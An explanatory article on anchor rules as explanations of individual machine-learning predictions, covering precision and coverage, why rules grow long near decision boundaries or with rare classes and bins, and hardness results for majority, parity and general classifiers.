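# When no short rule explains a prediction: how anchor explanations fail on complex models and high-dimensional inputs

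## What an anchor claims and how it can fail

An anchor is an if-then rule that explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. As long as the rule's conditions hold, the model almost always gives the same prediction, whatever the rest of the input looks like. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) gave the idea its standard form in *Anchors*. Their method, also called Anchors, searches for such rules.

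The method belongs to a family of techniques for explaining black-box models. A user can see such a model's input and output but cannot follow the computation between them by eye, because it runs through hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical parameters. Explaining the whole model may be hopeless, but explaining one prediction looks more promising, because a model that is complicated overall may still behave simply around one particular input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defines explaining a prediction as showing a person how the parts of the input (words in a text, patches of an image, symptoms in a patient's record) relate to the output.

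### From weights to rules

That 2016 paper introduced LIME, which generates altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The explanation is a short list of features with weights, positive for those that supported the prediction and negative for those that counted against it.

Such a list of weights doesn't show which inputs it is valid for. For the 2018 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a neural network to label film reviews as positive or negative. The network rated "This movie is not bad" as positive, and LIME gave the word "not" a positive weight. That weight is right around that one sentence, since the review would be negative without "not". But a reader who applies it to a second review, where the network treats "not good" as negative, will predict the wrong label.

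The anchor for the first review is the pair of words "not" and "bad". If both are present, the network almost certainly predicts positive. For the second review, the anchor is "not" and "good", and the prediction is negative. Each rule applies only to reviews that contain both of its words, so a reader can tell which reviews the rule doesn't cover.

The researchers tested this advantage on 26 students who had taken, or were taking, a machine learning course. After seeing explanations of a model's predictions, the students had to guess its predictions on new cases or answer "I don't know". On census records, students who had seen one anchor guessed on only 43.1% of the records, but all their guesses were right. Students who had seen one LIME explanation guessed on 89.2% of the records, and 68.3% of their guesses were right. On records of released prisoners, precision (the share of guesses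 that were right) was about the same after one LIME explanation (98.1%) as after one anchor (97.8%). After a second anchor, precision on the census records fell to 87.4%, slightly below the precision after two LIME explanations. These figures are rough because there were so few participants, but they fit the claim that people learn from a rule when not to guess.

### Precision and coverage

The model $f$ gives the prediction $f(x)$ for the input $x$. A predicate is a condition on one feature, such as "married" or "the word *bad* is present". A rule $A$ is a set of predicates, and $A(z)=1$ when the input $z$ satisfies all of them.

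To test a rule, Anchors generates altered copies of $x$ from a perturbation distribution, $D$, which depends on the kind of data. For a table, the method keeps the features that the rule names and takes the others from a different row of a dataset. For text, the method in the 2018 paper replaces words with similar ones of the same part of speech, while the public code by default replaces them with a placeholder (word masking). For an image, the method pastes another picture over some of the image's superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. $D(z\mid A)$ is the distribution of copies that satisfy the rule $A$.

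The precision of a rule is the share of those copies for which the model gives the original prediction:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z\mid A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two predictions agree and 0 when they differ, so the formula is just an average of hits and misses. A rule is an anchor for $x$ when $x$ satisfies it and its precision reaches a threshold $\tau$, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Coverage is the share of all altered copies to which the rule applies in the first place:

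$$\mathrm{cov}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\left[A(z)\right]$$

To illustrate the two numbers, suppose the method draws ten altered copies of "This movie is not bad", one of which happens to be unchanged, and the model labels them as follows.

| Copy | Altered review | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | This movie is not bad | positive |
| 2 | This film is not bad | positive |
| 3 | That movie was not bad | positive |
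| 4 | This story is not bad | positive |
| 5 | This movie is not good | negative |
| 6 | This film is not great | negative |
| 7 | This movie is very bad | negative |
| 8 | This story is really bad | negative |
| 9 | This movie is very good | positive |
| 10 | That film is truly great | positive |

The rule "*not* is present" applies to copies 1 to 6, so its coverage is 6/10. The model keeps the label "positive" in four of those six, which gives a precision of about 0.67, far short of the threshold. The same counting for other rules gives this:

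| Rule | Copies it applies to | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 1–10 | 1.0 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| *not* | 1–6 | 0.6 | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |
| *bad* | 1–4, 7, 8 | 0.6 | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |
| *not*, *bad* | 1–4 | 0.4 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| *movie*, *not*, *bad* | 1, 3 | 0.2 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| all five words | 1 | 0.1 | 1/1 = 1.00 |

Three rules meet the 0.95 precision threshold. The pair "not" and "bad" has the largest coverage, so it is the one to report. Copies 9 and 10 are positive without satisfying this rule, which is not a defect because an anchor is only a sufficient condition for the prediction. It gives no information about the prediction for inputs that do not satisfy it.

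Four hits out of four are thin evidence, of course. A rule with a true precision of only 0.8 would manage that about 41% of the time. For this reason Ribeiro and colleagues ask for precision above the threshold with high probability, and state the task as

$$\max_{A}\ \mathrm{cov}(A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\tau\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

with $\delta$ at 0.05. In words: among the rules that are almost certainly precise enough, find the one that applies most widely. Checking every rule is out of the question, since a review of 30 different words already allows more than a billion of them. The method therefore starts from the rule with no conditions, adds one predicate at a time, keeps the ten most precise candidates at each step, and draws new altered copies until it can tell the candidates apart.

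Precision and coverage both depend on the population they are computed over, and researchers use different populations. The 2018 formulas use altered copies of the input being explained. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines both over the distribution of the inputs themselves. For text, *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) defines coverage as the share of documents in a collection that contain the anchor's words. In its example of a restaurant review, the anchor "great, not, bad, fine" has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12, so about one review in eight contains all four words. The same coverage over altered copies of one review would mean that about one copy in eight contained them.

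### Why short rules stand in for wide ones

In *Nothing Else Matters*, a precursor to the 2018 paper, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) looked for the shortest rule, the one with the fewest conditions, rather than the one with the highest coverage. The rule's precision had to reach $1-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon=0.05$ in most of their experiments. They preferred short rules because people can read and apply them with less effort, and because longer rules cover less.

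The second reason is strictly true when one rule extends another, because an extra condition can never enlarge the set of inputs that qualify. For unrelated rules it is only a rough guide. In a table of people living in the United States, "born in Iceland" has one condition and covers almost nobody, while "married and over 30" has two and covers many. For text with word masking, the code masks each word outside the rule with probability one half, so a rule that fixes $k$ words of the review holds in a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all copies, which is a quarter for two words and about one in a thousand for ten. Maximising coverage and minimising length therefore select the same rules here, as *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) also notes. Lopardo and colleagues report that the public code minimises length, partly because users often have no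 collection of documents on which to measure coverage.

### Why there is always an answer

The last row of the second table holds for any input and any model. A rule that fixes every feature, called the full anchor, has a precision of exactly 1, because only the original input satisfies it and the model's prediction for it is unchanged. Ribeiro and colleagues point to this as a guarantee that the search always ends, since it can fall back on the full anchor. In the precursor, they had called a perfectly precise but useless rule of this sort trivial to obtain.

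Seldon's *Anchors*, a documentation page for the company's explanation software, warns of one practical exception. The threshold may be impossible to meet when the software sorts numerical features into bins. A predicate such as "age between 28 and 37" fixes the bin but lets the exact age vary, so the prediction may change even under a rule that names a bin for every feature. The software then returns the best rule it found, and the user has to check the reported precision to see that it falls below the threshold.

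A user therefore never sees a message that a prediction has no simple explanation, and has to look for signs of failure in the rule itself. These signs take several forms.

Excessive length is the easiest failure to see. The 2018 paper gives a nine-condition anchor for a census prediction about a person near the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the model's prediction changes. Seldon's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes long anchors as expected behaviour and gives another cause in tabular data. If most training rows belong to one class and the input belongs to the other, the altered copies of the input take on values typical of the majority class, which change the prediction. Only a rule that fixes many features can then keep the prediction the same.

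Anchors with tiny coverage are usually long, though a single condition on a rare value can also make coverage tiny. There is no sharp line between tiny and ordinary coverage, because ordinary anchors are narrow too. Ribeiro and colleagues applied anchors from three tabular datasets to unseen records. For models that predict bad loans, the anchors covered 16.6% to 28.6% of the records on average, depending on the type of model. For a neural network that predicts which prisoners will be arrested again, average coverage was 1.1%, and average precision was 93.4%, slightly below the precision threshold.

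At the other extreme, the rule has no conditions. This empty anchor has a coverage of 1, and it appears when the prediction stays the same under almost any change to the input. Suppose a fraud detector labels 97 of every 100 transactions legitimate. For any transaction with that label, the empty rule has a precision of about 0.97, so the search can stop before it adds a condition. The result is correct, but the customer learns nothing about this transaction in particular. Seldon notes that with images, the user sees a black picture.

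Several rules of the same length can pass the threshold, and the method then has no good basis for choosing among them. Lopardo and colleagues found that, on reviews the model classifies with great confidence, the public code in effect picks one at random, so a second run can highlight different words. Someone who sees only the first run has no way to know this and will naturally take its words as the reason for the prediction.

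Other rules are of no use beyond the input they explain. A person can look for "not" and "bad" in the next review, but an anchor for a photograph is a set of superpixels, and no other photograph contains those patches. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their image alterations do not allow explanations to be compared across images. The coverage of such a rule is measured only on versions of one picture with parts pasted over, so the rule largely loses its main advantage over weights, which is that people know when a rule applies.

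An anchor can be short, precise and readable and still mislead its reader, and this failure is the hardest to notice. Sometimes the cause is the altered copies used to measure precision. A text full of placeholders is unlike anything the model will process in use, so precision measured on such texts may be a poor guide to precision on real ones. But Günther and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of copies. They imagine a person who knows the type of model and its prediction for one input, and who therefore has a set of candidate models in mind. They call an explanation informative only if it leaves a less complex set of candidates, where complexity measures how well the set can fit random labels. Anchors are informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general, because a person who learns the rule and its precision is left with candidates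 that could still do practically anything on inputs the rule doesn't cover.

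## A census prediction near the decision boundary

When they discuss the limits of their method, Ribeiro and colleagues explain one prediction by a model that uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The record describes a married white man from the United States, older than 28 and at most 37, with a high school education and a blue-collar job at a private employer. He works no more than 40 hours a week, has no capital gains and has low capital losses. The model puts the probability that he earns more than $50,000 at 0.57, slightly above the 0.5 cutoff, so it labels him a high earner.

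His anchor has nine conditions: country, capital loss, race, relationship ("husband"), marital status, age, sex, education and occupation. It leaves out only three of the twelve features, which are type of employer, capital gains and weekly hours. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, almost any change to the record changes the prediction. For some other people in the same data, two facts are enough. Those who never married and have no capital gains or losses get the label "at most $50,000" almost regardless of their other features.

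### Why a small margin makes a long rule

A toy model shows where the extra conditions come from. It gives a person points for five features and predicts a high income if the total is 8 or more.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Married | 5 |
| University degree | 3 |
| Over 37 | 1 |
| Office job | 1 |
| Works more than 45 hours a week | 1 |

Ana has all five features and 11 points. Being married with a degree guarantees the 8 points she needs, so her anchor has only those two conditions. Ben has every feature except the degree, which gives him exactly 8 points. Losing any of his four features would change the label, so his anchor must include his marriage, age, job and hours. It can leave out "no degree" because gaining a degree could only add points.

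In general, let $s(x)$ be the person's score, $t$ the score at which the label changes, and $\ell_i$ the most points that a change in feature $i$ can cost. A rule $A$ guarantees the prediction when

$$\sum_{i\notin A}\ell_i\;\le\;s(x)-t$$

The right-hand side is the person's margin, and the rule can leave out features only if their possible losses add up to no more than that margin. Ana's margin is 3, which is large enough to leave out age, job and hours. Ben's margin is 0, so his rule must include every feature that could lower his score. If the model had more features of small weight, the rule for someone in Ben's position would be even longer.

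A rule needs only 95% precision, but Ben's rule still can't leave out his hours. Suppose a quarter of the people in the dataset have a degree, a quarter work long hours, and the two are independent. Without the hours in the rule, an altered copy keeps the label only if it has long hours or a degree, so the precision is $1-0.75^2\approx 0.44$.

The three features missing from the nine-condition rule fit the same pattern, although the census model is not a simple sum of points. The man's weekly hours are in the lowest bin and his capital gains are zero, so a change can only raise them, and higher values of both tend to go with higher predicted incomes. Most Americans, like him, have a private employer, so a value taken from another record will usually be the same.

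Three of the nine conditions (husband, married, male) give nearly the same information, probably because each altered copy mixes two records. If the rule fixes only "husband", a copy can be a husband who is female and never married. The model also labels these impossible people, and the rule needs more conditions to exclude them.

Precision also depends only on whether the predicted label stays the same. A copy whose probability falls from 0.57 to 0.49 counts as a miss, just like one whose probability falls to 0.02. So near the boundary, part of a rule's length comes from excluding copies whose probability has barely changed.

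### How bins add conditions

Another reason numerical features add conditions is that a predicate fixes only the bin, not the exact value. By default, Seldon's explanation software, Alibi, cuts these features at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the training data, according to the *anchor tabular* reference page. This puts about a quarter of the people in each of four bins.

Suppose one of these bins runs from 37 to 48, and the model predicts a high income from the age of 42. The applicant is 45. If ages are spread evenly within the bin, the share of copies that keep her label is

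$$\frac{48-42}{48-37}=\frac{6}{11}\approx 0.55$$

The wider condition "over 37" has higher precision because everyone above 48 also keeps the label. If 37 and 48 are the 50th and 75th percentiles, its precision is the average of 0.55 and 1, about 0.77. That is well below 0.95, so age alone cannot anchor the prediction, even though the prediction in this example depends only on age.

Other conditions help only if they move the age at which the model switches. For example, the model might switch at 42 for most people but at 35 for married people with a degree. Adding "married" and "degree" then puts the whole bin on the high-income side. The rule now has three conditions, two of which are there because the bin's edges don't match the age at which the model switches for most people. If no other feature moves the switch out of the bin, no rule reaches the precision threshold.

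Finer bins reduce the problem but also lower coverage. With ten equal bins instead of four, a tenth of people fall in the bin where the prediction switches, rather than a quarter, but a condition on any single bin also covers only a tenth of people. Some other methods search for better intervals instead of fixing them in advance.

### Rare classes and common classes

A prediction can be far from the boundary and still need a long rule, if few records share its label. With no conditions at all, an altered copy of a table row is simply another row of the dataset. The empty rule's precision is therefore the share $p$ of rows to which the model gives the same label as the input, whoever the person is. Now take a rule $A$. Let $a$ be the share of same-label rows that satisfy it, and $b$ the share of rows with the other label that satisfy it. If the altered copies were real rows that satisfy the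 rule (the mixing of records makes this an approximation), the precision would be

$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}$$

and it would reach the threshold $\tau$ when

$$\frac{a}{b}\;\ge\;\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The ratio $a/b$ measures how much more common the rule's conditions are among people with the same label than among the others. The rarer the label, the larger the ratio has to be. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that each new condition doubles the ratio.

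| Share of rows with the same label | Ratio needed for a precision of 0.95 | Conditions, if each doubles the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 | 10 |
| 25% | 57 | 6 |
| 50% | 19 | 5 |
| 75% | 6.3 | 3 |
| 97% | 0.6 | 0 |

Seldon's tutorial *Anchor explanations for income prediction* uses a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees (50 here), which is right on about 86% of the test records. For one person with the label "at most $50,000", the search finds the anchor "separated and female", with a precision of 0.95 and a coverage of 0.18. For a person with the label "more than $50,000", it finds no rule that reaches a precision of 0.95. The best rule it finds has seven conditions: some capital loss, husband, married, over 37, white, from the United States, male. Its precision is 0.71 and its coverage is 0.05. In this case the software prints a notice that the rule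 missed the 0.95 threshold.

Seldon attributes the failure to imbalance in the data, where roughly one person in four is a high earner. Imbalance explains why short rules fail, but not why a rule that fixes all twelve features would, because that rule leaves no feature free to take values typical of low earners. Unless the search stopped before trying such a rule, some of the failure must come from variation inside the bins.

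The condition on capital loss is a plausible cause. Most people report no capital loss, so the software's default cuts all fall at zero and leave only two bins, "none" and "any". But the amount may well matter to the model. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) trained a small decision tree to imitate another model on the same census data, and one of the tree's rules for low earners holds only up to a capital loss of $1,805.

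Seldon calls the missing anchor "a feature", since it can alert the user to an imbalanced dataset, and suggests balancing the data so that both classes get anchors. But a rule's precision on balanced data can differ from its precision in the population. A rule that just reaches 0.95 on data split evenly between the classes covers people with the label at 19 times the rate of people without it. In a population where a quarter of people have the label, the same ratio gives a precision of about 0.86.

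Ribeiro and colleagues used balanced data to train the boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) for their other tabular examples. If they did the same for the model that classified the man with the nine-condition rule, his 0.57 probability of being a high earner corresponds to about 0.3 in the actual census population. Without the balancing, the model would probably have classified him as a low earner, and his explanation would have been different.

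The bottom row of the table covers the fraud detector, whose anchors for legitimate payments are empty. For tabular data, Seldon overstates what an empty anchor means when it tells users that no salient subset of features "is necessary for the prediction to hold". If the detector labels a payment legitimate with a probability of 0.51, one small change might turn it into a suspected fraud. Its anchor is still empty, as is the anchor of a payment with a probability of 0.999, because the empty rule is tested on random payments unrelated to the one being explained.

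### How many records the rules cover

The coverage figures given earlier for loans and released prisoners come from a larger set of measurements in the 2018 paper, which used models of that time. Ribeiro and colleagues also measured LIME for comparison and gave it an advantage. A simulated user relied on a LIME explanation only when LIME's linear model was confident enough, and the researchers tuned the confidence cutoff on the test data until precision matched that of the anchors. They point out that a real user could not do this.

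| Data | Model | Anchor precision | Anchor coverage | LIME coverage at the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | logistic regression | 95.6% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| | boosted trees | 96.2% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| | neural network | 95.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Released prisoners | logistic regression | 95.8% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| | boosted trees | 94.8% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| | neural network | 93.4% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
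| Loans | logistic regression | 99.7% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| | boosted trees | 99.3% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| | neural network | 96.7% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

On each dataset, coverage is highest for logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of the features, and lowest for the neural network. This order would be expected if more flexible models have more intricate boundaries, though three datasets are not many. The loan anchors are wide because the predictions depend mostly on one feature, the applicant's credit score. A score of 649 or less is enough for the prediction "bad loan". Between 649 and 699, the score alone is not enough, and an anchor for "good loan" also has to specify the amount borrowed.

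A user can read several rules, and Ribeiro and colleagues describe a procedure for picking the ones that together cover the most validation records. For the boosted trees on the prisoner data, ten picked rules covered about 50% of the test records, while the average anchor covered 4.8%. Ten average rules with no overlap would cover 48%, so the procedure must favour rules that are wider than average. A nine-condition rule is unlikely to be picked. The picked rules give a fair idea of the model's broad behaviour, but they are least likely to help with the people near its boundary.

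Narrow rules can also contradict each other when two anchors with opposite predictions apply to the same record. Ribeiro and colleagues considered this possible but unlikely, because each rule has high precision and the picked rules overlap little. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports a rerun of the 2018 experiments on the same three datasets, with random forests added to the models. Conflicting anchors appeared for every combination of dataset and model. They were least frequent for random forests and most frequent for logistic regression, which had the widest anchors on all three datasets in 2018. The rerun compared all the anchors for the validation records, not a picked set, so it tests only whether high precision makes conflicts unlikely, not whether low overlap among picked rules does.

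More recently, State and colleagues measured rule length on 100 test records from the census data. They ran Anchors at three precision thresholds on a boosted-tree model with eight features instead of twelve.

| Threshold | Average number of conditions | Average coverage | Average measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.62 | 23.4% | 0.887 |
| 0.90 | 1.72 | 22.5% | 0.893 |
| 0.95 | 2.66 | 17.4% | 0.930 |

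Most of the change comes from raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95, which adds almost one condition on average. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 adds a tenth of a condition. In the last two rows the average precision is below the threshold, so at least some of the 100 rules must have fallen short of it.

By these averages, the typical census prediction needs two or three conditions, far fewer than the nine in this rule. The averages do not show how the extra length at the strictest threshold is distributed. Every rule may have gained about one condition, or a few records near the boundary may have gained five or six each. About 76% of the people in this dataset are low earners, so most of the 100 records probably had the label that is easier to anchor. Because of this and the smaller number of features, the 17.4% is not reliable evidence of progress over the 9.7% from 2018.

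State and colleagues' own tool, REASONX, takes its rules from a small decision tree that approximates the model, and it produces no rule when the tree's confidence is too low. With a tree of depth three and a required confidence of 0.95, it produced rules for 70% of the records. These rules had about three conditions and covered 69% of the population on average. The comparison with Anchors is biased toward REASONX, because the records REASONX skips are likely to include the hard ones, for which Anchors still has to produce an explanation.

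### Is a long rule still a good explanation?

Ribeiro and colleagues defend the nine-condition rule as accurate, and it shows that the prediction depends on a very specific combination of facts. But they concede that it generalises poorly and gives little other insight except that the record is near a decision boundary. In such cases, they write, a LIME explanation may be preferable because of the insight its weights can give, although readers may still apply those weights to people they do not fit. The census results in the 2018 table give this view some support. At equal precision, LIME covered about twice as many records as the anchors did, though only with a cutoff that nobody could set in practice.

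The defence is right about this man, but it is weaker as a general reading of long rules, because they have several causes. A confident prediction can get a long rule because its class is rare or because a bin edge fell in a bad place, and a fragile prediction in a very common class gets the empty rule. Seldon advises only that many conditions and a small coverage "might indicate" that the input is near the boundary. The model's own probability, where the user can see it, is a more direct sign. A long rule with a probability of 0.57 suggests that the input is near the boundary, while one with a probability of 0.99 is a reason to check the class balance and the bins.

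Alibi's explanation also includes the precision and coverage of each partial rule along the way, and examples of copies that satisfied the rule but got a different prediction. A user who finds that two conditions already gave a precision of 0.9 may reasonably prefer those two to a list of seven. For the census man, the partial rules would show which changes flip his label, and he would probably find that more useful than the nine conditions that keep it the same.

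A user can also lower the precision threshold from the start. State and colleagues found that lowering it from 0.95 to 0.90 shortened the average rule by about a third. This doesn't help people like Ben in the toy model, because dropping a single condition cuts the rule's precision from 1 to 0.44, and a threshold that low isn't worth setting.

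## Majority votes and parity: models with no short rule

The long rules for census records had causes in the data, such as a rare class, a badly placed bin edge or a person close to the decision boundary. But some functions have only long anchors even without these causes, however well a method searches. Two simple examples are majority vote (whether most features are "yes") and parity (whether the number of "yes" features is odd).

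Take $n$ features, each either "yes" or "no", with $n$ odd, and an input whose features are all "yes". To test a rule, the method keeps the features that the rule names and independently changes each of the others to "no" with probability 1/2. Lopardo and colleagues proved that word masking in the public code treats the words of a text the same way. Majority and parity each split the possible inputs evenly between the two labels, so neither class is rare.

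### A majority vote

Suppose a rule fixes $k$ features of the majority vote. The other $n-k$ features are coin flips, so on average half of them are "yes", with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n-k}/2$. The average total is $k+(n-k)/2$, which exceeds the $n/2$ needed for a majority by $k/2$. Dividing this lead by the standard deviation gives the precision:

$$\mathrm{prec}(k)\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{k/2}{\sqrt{n-k}/2}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{k}{\sqrt{n-k}}\right)$$

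Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. It reaches 0.95 at $z\approx1.645$. With 101 features, 15 conditions give $z\approx1.62$ and a precision of 0.947, just below the threshold, and 16 conditions give 0.959.

| Features | Conditions for a precision of 0.95 | Share of features | Coverage | Conditions for certainty | Precision with five conditions |
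|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 16 | 16% | 1 in 65,536 | 51 | 0.70 |
| 1,001 | 51 | 5% | 1 in $2\times10^{15}$ | 501 | 0.56 |
| 10,001 | 164 | 1.6% | 1 in $2\times10^{49}$ | 5,001 | 0.52 |

The rule length grows roughly as $1.645\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as many features need about ten times as many conditions. The square root appears because the total of the coin flips typically strays from its average by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, and the fixed features have to outweigh that. Certainty requires far more conditions, because the rule must then fix a majority of the features, as a formally sufficient set would. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 cuts the rules to 9, 27 and 84 conditions, but their length still grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

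Further down the table, the rule uses a smaller share of the features but has more conditions and covers fewer inputs. The rule that uses 1.6% of the features has 164 conditions, which nobody will read, although 1.6% of the pixels in an image would look like a very selective explanation. Nobody will get to apply the rule either, because each condition halves the coverage, regardless of the total number of features. A computer that drew a billion random inputs a second would need about 26 days, on average, to find one that satisfies even the 51-condition rule.

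A model with many features can still have short rules. For example, a function might check whether a string of zeros and ones contains three zeros in a row. If it does, fixing those three positions guarantees the answer, however long the string is. The majority vote has no such small group of decisive features, because every feature counts equally.

The rule's length does not depend on how close the vote was, either, so a unanimous vote and a vote won by one get rules of the same length. Suppose an input has 51 "yes" and 50 "no", and each unfixed feature keeps its value or switches with equal probability. The altered copies then have the same distribution as before, so fixing any 16 of the "yes" features again gives a precision of 0.959. In the income example, by contrast, a larger margin gave a shorter rule.

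A method can also cap the length and accept whatever precision results. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) takes this approach because the size of exact explanations is "often uncontrollable". It looks for at most $k$ features, where $k$ is a small constant, that minimize the probability of a wrong prediction. The last column of the table gives the resulting precision for a majority vote with a cap of five. With 10,001 features, the best five-condition rule is barely better than a coin toss, but readers can at least see this from its precision.

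### Parity

Now suppose the model labels an input "odd" if it has an odd number of "yes" features. The all-"yes" input gets the label "odd", since $n$ is odd. If a rule leaves at least one feature free, the altered copies can be paired so that the two copies in each pair differ only in that feature. One copy in each pair has an odd count and the other an even count, and both are equally likely, so the precision is exactly 1/2. With three features, for example, fixing the first two leaves the copies "yes, yes, yes" (odd) and "yes, yes, no" (even).

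For parity, a rule has a precision of 0.5 whether it fixes no features or all but one of 10,001. Only the full anchor qualifies at any threshold above 0.5, and the empty anchor qualifies at 0.5 or below. Lowering the threshold allowed a shorter rule for the majority vote, but here it makes no difference until the threshold reaches 0.5. Parity is a simple function, and a person can learn it in a sentence and predict every output correctly. An anchor, however, has to be a list of fixed values, and an incomplete list gives no information about whether a count is odd.

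Few real models compute the parity of all their inputs. A more familiar function is the AND of all features, as in a system that approves an application only if it passes all 40 checks. For an approved application, a rule that leaves $m$ checks to coin flips has a precision of $2^{-m}$, so again only the full anchor works. (A rejected application gets the empty anchor, since almost every random application fails some check.) *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) uses such a function in a proof, as a case where an input's smallest exact explanation is the whole input. The full anchor is a good explanation of an approval, because the applicant must keep passing all 40 checks. The parity model also gets a full anchor, even though changing any two features of an input at once keeps its label, so a user who sees only the anchor cannot tell the two models apart.

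The coin flips matter more for one function than for the other. If each free feature of the 101-feature majority vote stayed "yes" with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the empty rule would already have a precision of about 0.98, and the 16-condition rule would give way to no conditions at all. For parity, if each of $m$ free features stays "yes" with probability $q$, the precision is

$$\frac{1+(2q-1)^m}{2}$$

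Even at $q=0.9$, parity's precision is 0.90 with one feature left free and 0.82 with two. So the majority vote needs a long rule only because the altered copies destroy about half of the evidence, while parity needs one even when the copies change much less.

### A short rule that the search cannot see

Anchors may return a long rule even when a short one exists. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, give an example with $d$ features in which the prediction depends only on the parity of two, $i$ and $j$. Fixing both gives a precision of 1, but fixing either one alone gives 1/2, the same as fixing any irrelevant feature. Anchors adds whichever condition raises precision most, so in its first round it cannot distinguish $i$ and $j$ from the irrelevant features.

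Suppose the search keeps one candidate and breaks ties at random. It adds irrelevant features until it picks $i$ or $j$, then finds the other in the next round. The expected length of the rule is $(d+1)/3+1$, which is about 11 conditions for 30 features and 335 for 1,000. In the worst case, the rule contains all $d-2$ irrelevant features along with $i$ and $j$. Keeping ten candidates at each step, as Anchors does, makes the search more likely to find $i$ or $j$ early, but Blanc and colleagues note that similar hard functions exist for that version.

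Their own algorithm also adds one feature at a time, but at each step it fixes the feature that most reduces the model's noise sensitivity. This is the probability that the prediction changes when each feature independently has a small chance of being redrawn at random. With a redraw chance of 0.1, each feature flips with probability 0.05, and the parity of features $i$ and $j$ changes with probability $2\times0.05\times0.95=0.095$. Fixing $i$ lowers this to 0.05, because only $j$ can then change the prediction. Fixing an irrelevant feature leaves it at 0.095, so the algorithm fixes one of the two relevant features first.

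### How hard short rules are to find

Whether a better measure could rescue the search in every case is a question for complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with their size. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, studied models written as circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. They call a set $S$ of features $\delta$-relevant for the input $x$ if

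$$P_y\big(f(y)=f(x)\mid y_S=x_S\big)\ge\delta$$

where $y$ is a random input made of fair coin flips and $y_S=x_S$ means that it agrees with $x$ on the features in $S$. This is an anchor with a precision threshold of $\delta$, and as with word masking, the widest anchor is also the shortest.

They prove that, for any $\delta$ strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether a $\delta$-relevant set of at most $k$ features exists is complete for the class $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$. Problems in this class can be hard in two ways at once. There are too many sets to try one by one, and checking a single set exactly amounts to counting how many ways of filling in the other features keep the prediction.

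Sampling removes the second difficulty if the user can accept unreliable answers for precisions just below the threshold. The 2019 preprint of *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* gives a test that uses $2\ln 3/\gamma^2$ random copies to tell a precision of at least $\delta$ from one below $\delta-\gamma$, with at most a one-in-three chance of error. For $\gamma = 0.05$, that is 879 copies, regardless of the number of features. Repeating the test can make an error as unlikely as the user wants.

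Choosing among the sets is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues show that, even with the grey zone, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest size, for any $\alpha>0$, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The full anchor is always within a factor of $d$ because it has $d$ conditions, so no efficient method is guaranteed to do much better than naming every feature.

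The proof turns a well-known hard problem into a search for a short rule. The problem is to decide whether a logical formula with $m$ variables can be made true by some choice of true and false for those variables. The proof replaces each variable with a block of $q$ features joined by AND. If a rule fixes the whole block to "yes", the variable is true. If the rule leaves the block to coin flips, the variable is almost certainly false, because all $q$ flips would have to come up "yes" to make it true. Choosing a rule is therefore equivalent to choosing true or false for every variable.

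The model also predicts "yes" if $M$ further features are all "yes", like the approval system with its 40 checks. If some choice makes the formula true, a rule with at most $mq$ conditions preserves the prediction. For 20 variables and a threshold of 0.95, nine features per block are enough, so the limit is 180 conditions. If no choice makes the formula true, the rule must contain nearly all of the $M$ further features, and $M$ can be much larger than $mq$. An efficient method that always found a rule reasonably close in length to the shortest one would therefore also determine whether the formula can be true.

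This is a worst-case result. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that the task may still be possible in practice, where heuristics often solve problems that are hard in theory. Limiting the size of the model would not remove the difficulty, because neural networks with a fixed number of layers and bounded weights can represent the hard cases. Any way around it would have to rely on regularities in what networks learn from real data, which the researchers say are not yet well enough understood. The theorems also assume that altered copies are generated by fair coin flips. For many other ways of generating them, the researchers only conjecture that the problem remains hard.

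They prefer coin flips to more realistic copies because coin flips can expose a classifier's faults. A faulty classifier might detect boats by the presence of water. If every altered copy is a realistic picture of a boat on water, fixing the boat always preserves the prediction, and the rule hides the fault. Coin flips vary the water independently of the boat, so only fixing the water keeps the prediction stable.

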